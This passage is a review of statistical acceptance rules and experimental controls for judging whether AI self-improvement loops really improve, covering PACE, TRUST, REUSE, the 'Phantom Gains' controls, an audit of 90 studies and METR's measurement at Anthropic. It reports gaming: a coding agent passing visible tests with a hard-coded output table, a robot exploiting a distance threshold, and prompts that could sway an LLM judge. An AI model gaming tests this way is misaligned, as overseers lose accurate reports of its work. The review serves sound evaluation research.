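Drawing new items each round, the obvious fix, did worse than reusing the same items in the one setting where Hu and Tang tried it. Over three runs, the loop with new items accepted 33 changes instead of 16 and gained 14.4 points instead of 21.3. When most proposals are harmful, new items give each one another chance to score well by luck. Three runs are too few to be conclusive, and the loops with new items also had fewer valid candidates to choose from.

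### A test that stays valid whenever it stops

A stricter acceptance rule could demand evidence that a higher score is more than luck. Shawn (2026), in *PACE*, proposed a test based on betting:

1. Run the current version and the candidate on the same items, and ignore items on which both are right or both are wrong.
2. Start with a wealth of 1. On each remaining item, bet half of the current wealth that the candidate is the one that got it right. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5.
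3. Accept the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20. Reject it if the items run out first.

If the candidate is no better than the current version, each bet is fair at best, since the average of 1.5 and 0.5 is 1. A player who starts with 1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. This limit holds however often the loop checks the total, so the loop can check after each item and stop early. An ordinary significance test loses its guarantee if it is checked repeatedly and stopped at the first good result.

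Eight wins without a loss are enough for PACE to accept the candidate, as are ten wins with one loss. But because the bet is fixed, wealth tends to shrink unless the candidate wins more than 63% of the items on which the two versions differ, so PACE will usually miss a smaller improvement, no matter how many items it has.

Shawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models that rewrote their prompts, reusing the same 40 items. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, and removing it brought a large gain. Greedy acceptance made at least three changes per run on average, of which 30% to 42% did not help. PACE accepted only the real improvement. Both rules ended with a 57-point gain for the 1.5B model.

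A second experiment served as a null control: no large improvement was available, and scores varied only because of random sampling. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE made fewer than one change per run and stayed at the starting level. A simpler paired test with a fixed number of items did about as well in both experiments, so most of the benefit came from requiring strong evidence rather than from PACE's particular test. Hu and Tang's main study did not reproduce the loss of accuracy under greedy acceptance.

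The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so a loop that tests 100 useless candidates could accept five on average. The limit also holds only if the loop chose the candidate without using the test items. It does not hold if the loop picks the best of four candidates on those items or reuses items from earlier rounds.

### A limit on any false acceptance

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Such proofs are impractical for systems that learn from noisy data. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test and limits the chance of accepting even one false improvement in the entire run.

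The method divides a total error budget δ among the tests. One way is to allow the k-th test an error probability of

α_k = δ / [k(k + 1)]

These amounts never add up to more than δ, even if the loop runs forever. With δ at 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. Each test uses up its share of the budget even if the candidate fails. With Shawn's bets, the first candidate would need ten straight wins to be accepted, the second 12 and the tenth 19. The loop must finalize each candidate and its share of the budget before drawing fresh evidence to test it.

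In one run on image classification, for example, the first candidate was 11.9 points better than its predecessor on 25,000 fresh comparisons, so the loop installed it. The next candidate gained 0.4 points on the development data but showed no gain on the fresh comparisons, so the loop rejected it.

Such strict limits can prevent improvement. In one simulation, a test had a 29% chance of detecting a small real gain at the usual 5% level, but less than a 5% chance at the stricter level used for the tenth test. In other simulations, Wu and colleagues' method made a false acceptance in at most 0.2% of runs, compared with up to 4% when every test used the 5% level. But it ended with lower performance and needed more evaluations, and nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes that made no difference.

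### A limit on the share of false acceptances

A loop that accepts 20 improvements and one mistake has done well, but it has broken a limit on any false acceptance. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) therefore limits the false evolution rate, the expected share of accepted updates that are unacceptably worse than what they replaced. Its method, TRUST, treats an update as unacceptable if it lowers the true score by at least ε. Gao, Qi and Cui set ε at 10 points and q, the limit on the rate, at 30%.

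TRUST begins with an error budget B₁ = q. In round t, with R updates accepted so far, it tests the candidate at the level

α_t = min[α_max, ρ_t · B_t · (R + 1)]

and then reduces the budget:

B_{t+1} = B_t − α_t / (R + 1)

α_max is a fixed cap, and ρ_t is the fraction of the remaining budget to use. By default, TRUST spreads the budget evenly over the remaining rounds. A language model reads the candidate and the loop's history and can raise or lower the fraction within set limits. A poor adjustment may waste budget but doesn't break the guarantee.

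With 30 rounds and the default fractions, each round uses 0.01, so the first test has a level of 1%. After four acceptances, the same 0.01 gives a level of 5%, because one mistake would be a smaller share of the accepted changes. Each acceptance makes the next one easier, whereas the Statistical Gödel Machine becomes stricter with every test.

The evidence for a candidate is a product over the test items:

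evidence = Π [1 + η(Y − u) / u]

Here Y is 1 if the candidate succeeds where the current version fails, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for the reverse, with values in between for partial scores. η is the bet size, and u is the average Y of a barely unacceptable candidate. TRUST accepts the candidate once the evidence reaches 1/α_t.

For fresh items and a 10-point tolerance, u is 0.45. If η is 0.5, a win multiplies the evidence by 1.61, a tie by 1.06 and a loss by 0.5. Ties count in the candidate's favour because a version 10 points worse would lose more often. The experiments averaged the evidence from four bet sizes.

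Reused items need a correction, which TRUST makes by raising the standard:

u = (1 − ε)/2 + ζβ

ζ is the probability that the next item has appeared in an earlier test, and β is the allowance for reuse. The guarantee assumes that, on reused items, the average Y of an unacceptable candidate is no higher than (1 − ε)/2 + β. Gao and colleagues set β at 0.01, which means that a candidate that is really 10 points worse must still look at least 8 points worse on reused items. They offer no way to estimate β from data. Hu and Tang found scores that were too high by much more than 2 points, though on far smaller sets and for versions that the loop had selected for their high scores.

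### Do stricter rules produce better systems?

Gao and colleagues tested TRUST on agents that changed their own prompts, memory and workflow. They used two models and three benchmarks: HotpotQA and DROP, which contain questions about texts, and APPS, which contains programming problems. In each of 30 rounds, the loop tested a candidate on 40 items from a pool of 200. The researchers measured true performance on another 300 items. The table shows averages across the six combinations of model and benchmark, with five runs of each.

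| Acceptance rule | Accepted updates that brought no improvement | Real improvements accepted | Final gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.6% | 50.6% | 23.6 |
| PACE | 1.1% | 8.4% | 22.4 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine (best of two versions) | 0% | 0.6% | 2.8 |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 14.3% | 24.8 |

TRUST reduced the share of useless or harmful updates from 45.59% to 2.78%. This measure is stricter than the guarantee, which ignores losses of less than 10 points. One greedy run on APPS shows the kind of mistake TRUST avoids. The agent added an instruction to check each program against the first example. Four of the 40 test programs improved and two got worse, so the greedy rule accepted the change, but it lowered the score on the held-out problems.

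Hu and Tang reached a less favourable conclusion about acceptance rules. They tried a standard significance test, a rule calibrated on earlier runs, and a rule that chose a candidate on half of the items and confirmed it on the other half. None reliably beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 items, the calibrated rule ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance and the confirmation rule 1.6 points below, though both differences could be due to chance. On TREC, the significance test ended 7.4 points below greedy acceptance with the smaller model and 12.3 points below with the larger one.

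The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. TRUST beat the other statistical rules in all six settings, but it beat greedy acceptance in only four, and by 1.2 points on average. Even in Gao and colleagues' experiments, PACE ended slightly below greedy acceptance on average. Hu and Tang could not test TRUST because it appeared a month later, and they tested the published form of PACE only on single decisions.

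The experiments also differed in how easily statistical rules could detect real improvements. Gao and colleagues planted weaknesses in the starting agent, so large, easily detected improvements were possible. Each of their tests used 40 items drawn from a larger pool. Hu and Tang compared the rules on sets of 16 and 64 items. On 16 items, a candidate must lead by at least eight wins to pass PACE, and few real improvements are that large.

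The Statistical Gödel Machine was a weak baseline in the TRUST experiments. One of its two versions used Hoeffding's inequality, which requires a very large lead when there are few items. With 40 items and the settings used, the first candidate had to beat the current version by about 32 points, and the tenth by about 47. Wu and colleagues also describe tests that need less evidence.

Lock-in may explain why better single decisions don't add up to better runs. Hu and Tang tested single decisions on 16 fresh items and found that greedy acceptance lowered true accuracy by 0.47 points per decision, while the calibrated rule raised it by 0.28. In a whole run with reused items, the current version's lucky score already makes greedy acceptance stricter, so a statistical rule has less to correct. If the rule is too strict, it then rejects real improvements.

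### When later candidates depend on earlier scores

None of the three rules fully handles a benchmark that also guides the search. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, distinguish three causes of false acceptances: picking the best of several candidates, repeating the test over many rounds, and designing later candidates using earlier results on the same items. Dividing an error budget among the tests addresses the first two but not the third, because a candidate adapted to the test items can do well on them without being better in general.

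Their method, REUSE, restricts what the search can learn. The model that proposes changes is told which candidate won, if any, but sees no scores or failed items from the evaluation set. The evaluation items can then influence later candidates only through the sequence of past decisions, and the number of possible sequences is finite. With K candidates per round and p acceptances before round t, it is

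C(t − 1, p) · K^p

where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose the rounds with an acceptance. REUSE divides its error budget over all these sequences and the K candidates that follow each one. In the tenth round, with four candidates per round and two earlier acceptances, there are 576 sequences and 2,304 possible comparisons. Each gets an error probability of about 1.6 in 100 million, so a candidate needs at least 26 wins without a loss. A set of 16 items could never provide that.

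Sun and colleagues used much larger evaluation sets. In each of 200 rounds, a Qwen2.5 7B model proposed up to eight changes to a program that predicts forest types. The table shows results for 30 runs with 2,000 evaluation items. Sun and colleagues measured the true gains on 50,000 other items.

| Acceptance rule | True gain (points) | Changes accepted per run | False acceptances, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
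| Greedy, best of eight | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 |
| 5% test for each candidate, similar to PACE | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 |
| Budget split evenly over all tests | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 |

REUSE did much better than an even split, although it protects against more kinds of error. This is probably because it spends far more of its budget in the first rounds, when large improvements are still available. With 10,000 items, the even split nearly caught up, at 6.90 points against 7.19 for REUSE.

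Greedy acceptance again matched the final performance of the best statistical rule, despite 75 false acceptances. Most of those changes must have done little damage, or later improvements must have made up for it. REUSE reached the same performance with a quarter as many changes, which matters if each change needs human review or is hard to undo. Its final score on the evaluation items was 0.05 points too high, compared with 0.43 for greedy acceptance. However, REUSE needs separate development data, since the proposing model can't learn from its failures on the evaluation set.

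### Why a biased scorer passes every test

All these rules ask whether a candidate's expected score is higher than the current version's. The studies above scored answers against known labels, so a higher expected score meant better performance on the task. When a model judges the answers, the measured gain also includes any change in the judge–truth gap:

expected measured gain = change in accuracy + change in the judge–truth gap

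Judge bias that affects both versions equally cancels out when their scores are compared. But if a change makes wrong answers more convincing to the judge, the new version's score rises relative to the old one's, and the increase counts as improvement in a statistical test.

In the earlier example, the model is right 40% of the time, and the judge accepts 70% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. A new prompt could leave accuracy unchanged but make wrong answers more persuasive, so that the judge accepts 60% of them. Overall acceptance would rise from 52% to 64%. If the other verdicts stayed the same, the new prompt would win on 12% of the items and never lose. PACE would accept it after about 67 items, and the stricter rules would also accept it, but after more items.

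As with the lenient judge of skills, more data makes this mistake more certain. Wu and colleagues state that an error budget can't fix a badly chosen objective, contaminated test data or a changed evaluator. With enough similar contracts, every decision rule described here would have let the contract checker delete its tax rules.

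## Experimental designs that show whether a loop has improved

A held-out check with correct labels would have shown that the contract checker was getting worse. But a higher score on such a check doesn't prove that a loop works. The test may be noisy, the training run may have been lucky, any extra training might have helped as much, or the same computing power might have produced the same gain without a loop. Ruling out each explanation requires a separate comparison.

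### An untrained copy in the same evaluation

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on its own filtered answers for three rounds and ran the same tests on an untrained copy. Any gain or loss in the untrained copy's scores comes from the evaluation itself, so they could measure how much apparent change was an artefact. Besides average accuracy, they counted the individual problems that a model learned to solve and those it could no longer solve. They found seven mistakes in this kind of measurement, each of which would have led them to a wrong conclusion.

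One is to judge a problem by a single answer. With random sampling switched off, a model should answer the same way every time. Yet the frozen copy, tested twice on 200 maths problems, appeared to learn six and lose nine. After real training, the same counts would have suggested that the loop destroyed more ability than it created. Most of the changes came from the way servers process requests in batches. Sending requests one at a time reduced the share of changed verdicts from 8% to 2%. The team's remedy was to draw 128 answers per problem and use two thresholds:

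thresholds = 1/2 ± 2√(1/(4 × 128)), or about 41% and 59%

A problem counts as solved once the share of correct answers reaches the upper threshold, and as unsolved once that share falls below the lower one. Between the thresholds, the problem keeps its previous status. Under this rule, the frozen copy gained no solved problems and lost one.

Researchers can also mistake chance successes for new ability. A common measure takes the problems that the original model failed on all 128 attempts and counts how many the trained model solves at least once. By this measure, the frozen copy "gained" 7 of 25 problems (28%), solving each exactly once in 128 attempts. A model trained by majority vote scored 14%, which could have been mistaken for new ability without the frozen copy's result.

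Requiring two correct answers does not solve this. The frozen copy scored zero under that rule, but the null had been measured only once, which is not enough. Every training run began with a new evaluation of the untrained model, so the team had 11 evaluations, or 110 ordered pairs to compare. Across all the pairs, the null was 5.8%, higher than the majority-vote model's 4.8%. With only four evaluations, the estimate could have been anywhere from 2.2% to 9.8%. Nine evaluations were needed to keep it within 2 points of the full estimate.

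The team then dropped the threshold and pooled the 11 evaluations, which gave 1,408 answers per problem. They tested whether the trained model's success rate on each problem was higher than the rate in the pooled answers. The test detected no improvement in any held-out evaluation of the untrained model. It detected improvement on 19 of 60 competition problems after majority-vote training and on 36 after training on answers from a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b.

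The difference was largest on the 22 problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts. Training on the stronger model's answers improved 8 to 11 of these per run, while self-training improved 0 to 2. This fits the view that self-training mostly sharpens existing abilities. On the ten problems that the untrained model never solved, the difference was not statistically significant.

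### Length limits, small tests and lucky runs

A fixed limit on answer length can make a better model look worse. The model trained on gpt-oss-120b's answers copied that model's long-winded style, and the share of its answers that hit the limit, which the test counted as wrong, rose from 16.5% to 65.3%. On 1,163 problems of medium difficulty, it appeared to lose the ability to solve 177 and gain the ability to solve 161, the worst result of any method. Among the answers it finished, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 84.5%. That increase may overstate the improvement, since easier problems tend to need shorter answers, but the apparent losses are not evidence that the model lost ability.

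Small tests caused two more mistakes. A pilot with 112 problems produced only 24 gains and losses per method, but the team needed about 249 to tell two methods apart. The pilot would have supported the conclusion that the methods were equally destructive. In a test of ten harmful requests, the refusal rate appeared to fall by 10 points after self-training, but the drop disappeared with 50 requests. Even the 50-request test was unreliable. For the majority-vote model, three repeats on the same stored weights gave changes of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points. Xu, Yan and colleagues conclude only that any change is smaller than about 11 points.

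The remaining mistake is to rely on one training run. For each self-training method, the table compares three runs that differed only in their random seed.

| Run | Answer-key filter: problems lost per problem gained | Answer-key filter: accuracy (points) | Majority vote: problems lost per problem gained | Majority vote: accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | +5.6 | 0.55 | +4.0 |
| 2 | 0.74 | +5.6 | 1.53 | −2.8 |
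| 3 | 0.45 | +6.9 | 1.33 | −1.0 |

A researcher with only the first run would have concluded that majority vote did less damage. The usual error estimate, which resamples the test problems, would have given little warning. For the first majority-vote run, on the full set of problems, the estimated range for the ratio of losses to gains was 0.46 to 0.79.

Some losses remained after all these corrections. The models trained with the two self-training methods lost 106 and 88 of the 1,163 problems, compared with a typical 8 for the untrained model, even though average accuracy rose in both runs. The team chose these problems because a model could easily gain or lose them, so the losses would be smaller on an ordinary test.

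In one run of a reinforcement-learning version, the loop's own signals improved even as the model collapsed into endless repetition. Between two rounds, the majority vote's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 85.1% and the model's answers agreed more often, while the share of test answers that hit the length limit rose from 47% to 96%.

All of these results come from one model family and three short rounds of training. But most of the controls took little extra work because they reused evaluations the study already had.

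### What 90 studies reported

Few studies use such controls. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) searched for papers on recursive self-improvement posted up to 17 October 2026 and found 90 that described their own system in those terms. The table shows how many reported each design.

| Design | Studies |
|---|---|
| Some evaluation of the final product beyond the development tasks | 81 (90%) |
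| Evaluation on tasks that played no part in selection | 54 (60%) |
| Audit across rounds or checkpoints | 39 (43%) |
| Comparison with an alternative at a matched budget | 33 (37%) |
| At least two audited runs of the whole loop | 20 (22%) |
| Null control, such as shuffled feedback | 17 (19%) |
| Acceptance rule that accounts for noise | 17 (19%) |

Only six studies combined a per-round audit, repeated runs and a budget-matched comparison.

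The figures for product evaluation are probably too favourable. An AI assistant did most of the coding, and a person independently coded a random sample. A third reader sided with the person in 174 of the 177 cases where the two disagreed. Among the 22 sampled studies that described their own system as recursive self-improvement, 45% used tasks that played no part in selection and 14% audited repeated runs. A missing control gives readers less reason to believe that a system improved, but it doesn't show that the system failed to improve.

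Chen, Zhu and Zheng also calculate what a loop reports when improvement is impossible. Suppose it tests N proposals that are all exactly as good as the starting system, and the errors in their scores are independent. A greedy loop then accepts an average of

accepted changes = 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1)

With 99 proposals, the loop accepts 4.2 changes on average. If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 7 points, the winner's curse raises the reported score by an average of 17.6 points.

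Real loops reuse test items, so their errors are not independent and the formula is only a rough guide. Running the same loop with shuffled feedback measures the false gain directly. Evaluating a frozen copy can't replace this control, because it measures the noise in the test but not the effect of selecting winners.

Even a held-out test can't show whether a loop has improved if its definition of success is wrong. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a robotics loop that accepted a change only after it passed replays, trials in new scenes and a held-out task. In 123 rounds, the robot never completed its target task. The evaluator counted a reach as successful if it came within a certain distance of the target, and the agent learned to stop exactly at that distance.

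### A better product or a better improver

A loop can produce a better system without becoming better at improving systems. For example, a fixed procedure that proposes good changes will raise the system's score round after round. Recursive self-improvement in the strong sense requires the improver, the part that proposes changes, to get better as well.

The product's history usually can't show whether the loop has improved, because the product and the improver change together. Chen, Zhu and Zheng give an example with two systems, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver raises A's score by 0.1 and B's by 0.8. If an early improver works on A and a later one works on B, the later one seems far better, although the two are equally good. Comparing improvers only on systems with the same starting score doesn't solve the problem, because A and B both start at zero.

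A same-start comparison tests whether the improver itself has gotten better. Researchers give the earlier and later versions of the improver identical copies of one system and equal budgets, then compare the results on a held-out test. In MetaRSI, one of the systems in the audit, the updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. A result from one starting system may not hold for others, so using several makes the test stronger.

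Of the 90 studies, 26 claimed a better improver. Four of these made a same-start comparison at a matched budget, and three more made one without stating that the budgets were equal. Seven compared a full run in which the improver could change with a run in which it stayed fixed. This comparison shows whether letting the improver change is worthwhile, but it doesn't isolate the later improver's skill, because the two runs soon work on different systems. Nine studies made other comparisons, and three made no comparison.

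A later improver doesn't always do better than an earlier one when both start from the same system. In STOP, a program that rewrites its own improvement code, the rewritten improver helped when it used GPT-4 but not when it used GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. The AIDE² researchers compared an agent that their system had discovered with one that people had designed, and had each improve the same starting system three times. The discovered agent finished at 0.780 and the human-designed one at 0.782, a result the researchers called inconclusive.

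### Tests that a model writes and tests that it can see

A loop that writes its own tests is cheap to run, but the tests can favour the model that wrote them. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), three models wrote texts in Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three translated every text into English, and the model that wrote each text graded the translations. The table gives the average rank of each model's translations, where 1 is the best possible.

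| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model came first on its own test. Part of the advantage came from writing the texts. When an independent metric graded the translations, models ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places better on their own texts than on the others' texts. The advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places when the models also graded the translations themselves.

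The bias probably arises because models produce a narrow range of text in languages they know poorly, and each repeats patterns it can translate easily. Choosing more varied texts reduced the bias, and translation from English into Bemba or Aymara showed little of it. On English chat prompts, the bias was close to zero for Gemini and Claude but about 0.2 places for GPT-4.1. The team had no human rankings of the translations, so they measured each model's bias by comparing its rankings with those of the other two models.

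The experiment compared different models, not successive versions of one. But if the latest version in a loop writes the test, it may gain a similar advantage over its predecessors. Writing the test before the loop starts and keeping it unchanged removes that possibility.

Tests written by people can also mislead if the agent can see them. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked features one at a time, while hidden tests combined the same features, as real use would. The measure is

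gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gaps were often large. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in the reference program's size, though program size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

In the most extreme case, an agent asked to build a compiler instead stored the expected output of each visible test in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

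Zhao and colleagues call the gap a measure of reward hacking, but deliberate cheating was rare. Most failures came from features that worked separately but not together. A gap can arise even when nothing exploits the tests. A program that handles each feature correctly 95% of the time would pass only about 86% of tests that combine three features, if its errors are independent. The size of a gap is therefore hard to interpret by itself. If the gap widens from round to round because only the visible score is rising, that is better evidence that the loop is fitting its tests.

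Neither more search nor better visible tests reliably closed the gap. Adding visible tests that combined features reduced the gap from 35 to 9 points on a database task but increased it by 25 points on the compiler task.

### Measuring a whole laboratory

Companies that use AI to build better AI also run a self-improvement loop, though people still direct it. METR, an independent evaluation group, spent 11 weeks studying this loop at Anthropic. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8).

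METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It also considered new staff, new data and a research breakthrough, among other explanations. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that these might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgment.

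The measured acceleration comes from a before-and-after comparison with no control group, because Anthropic can't be compared with a version of itself that works without AI. Staff using the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, far more than the measured acceleration. Both figures can be right if other parts of the work limit overall progress, but the difference shows why self-reports can't replace a measure of that progress. A laboratory could get closer to a same-start comparison by giving older and newer models identical research projects and equal computing budgets.

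METR reported on 20 November 2026 that research abilities were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. One reason is that few test tasks remain hard enough. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimate of the longest tasks one model could handle ranged from 5 to 66 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can grade, and that internal data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter task lengths in everyday work.

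Whether progress has accelerated and whether AI has contributed to it are separate questions, as two statements from Google DeepMind show. In October 2026, according to the news site Decrypt, the company reported no significant acceleration in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. In an interview that The News International reported on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains. The statements could both be true if AI helped maintain a pace that would otherwise have slowed. Neither includes an estimate of progress without AI.

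### An audit plan for a small loop

A small loop is much easier to test, because its developers can run the missing comparisons. Suppose a model with a few billion parameters answers 256 maths questions per round, judges its answers without an answer key and trains on the verdicts. After three rounds, it has used 768 questions. The developers want to know whether the loop raises accuracy by at least 5 points. They could train four versions, or arms, on the same questions and the same number of examples:

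| Arm | What changes | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Self-judging loop | Nothing | – |
| Shuffled verdicts | The verdicts on each question go to its answers at random | Any training on the model's own answers would help as much |
| Answer key | Exact matches replace the judge's verdicts | The training or test is too weak to reveal an improvement |
| One long round | The original model answers and judges all 768 questions before training | The same budget would achieve as much without repetition |

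Six runs per arm make 24 runs, and each begins by evaluating the untrained model again. This gives the developers 24 measurements for the null distribution, well above the nine that Xu, Yan and colleagues needed.

The developers need to fix the number of runs in advance, and how many they need depends on how much the results vary between runs. The three majority-vote runs in *Phantom Gains* had a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. If this loop varies as much, three runs would detect a true gain of 5 points only about 30% of the time, while six would detect it about 80% of the time. With six runs in each of two arms, the difference between the arms would have to be about 6 points to be detected about 80% of the time.

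The held-out test could contain 1,000 questions that come from neither the model nor its training data, and the model could answer each one 16 times. For a fixed set of questions, the standard error from randomly sampling answers is at most 0.4 percentage points for each accuracy figure. Testing every run at the start and after each round takes about 1.5 million answers. At the average cost per answer in *Phantom Gains*, the whole experiment would cost around $1,400.

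Developers should report the final round, even if an earlier one scored higher. They should also record how many answers hit the length limit, and have the judge grade the held-out answers after each round to measure the gap between its grades and the true results. If a task has no answer key, they need an outcome measure the loop can't access, such as the isolated simulator Park and Choi used.

The developers should also decide beforehand how they will read the results:

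- **Evidence against the loop:** The 95% interval for its average gain lies entirely below 5 points, while the answer-key arm clearly improves. With the variation assumed here, an average gain of 1 point would have an interval of about −2.7 to +4.7 and would meet this condition.
- **An exploited judge:** The judge accepts more answers in each round, but accuracy stays flat.
- **No visible benefit from judging:** The arm with shuffled verdicts gains about as much as the loop.
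- **No visible benefit from repetition:** The arm with one long round gains about as much as the loop.
- **An inconclusive experiment:** The answer-key arm doesn't improve either, so the training may have been too short or the test too weak.

A claim that the judge has improved needs a same-start comparison, which trains copies of the same original model on the old and new judges' verdicts. The developers would save the original model's answers from the first round, have the third-round judge grade them, and train six new copies of the original model on those verdicts. They would compare these copies with the loop's own models after round one, which trained on the same answers with the original judge's verdicts. If the new copies are no more accurate than the round-one models, the experiment gives no evidence that the loop improved its judge, even if its answers did improve.
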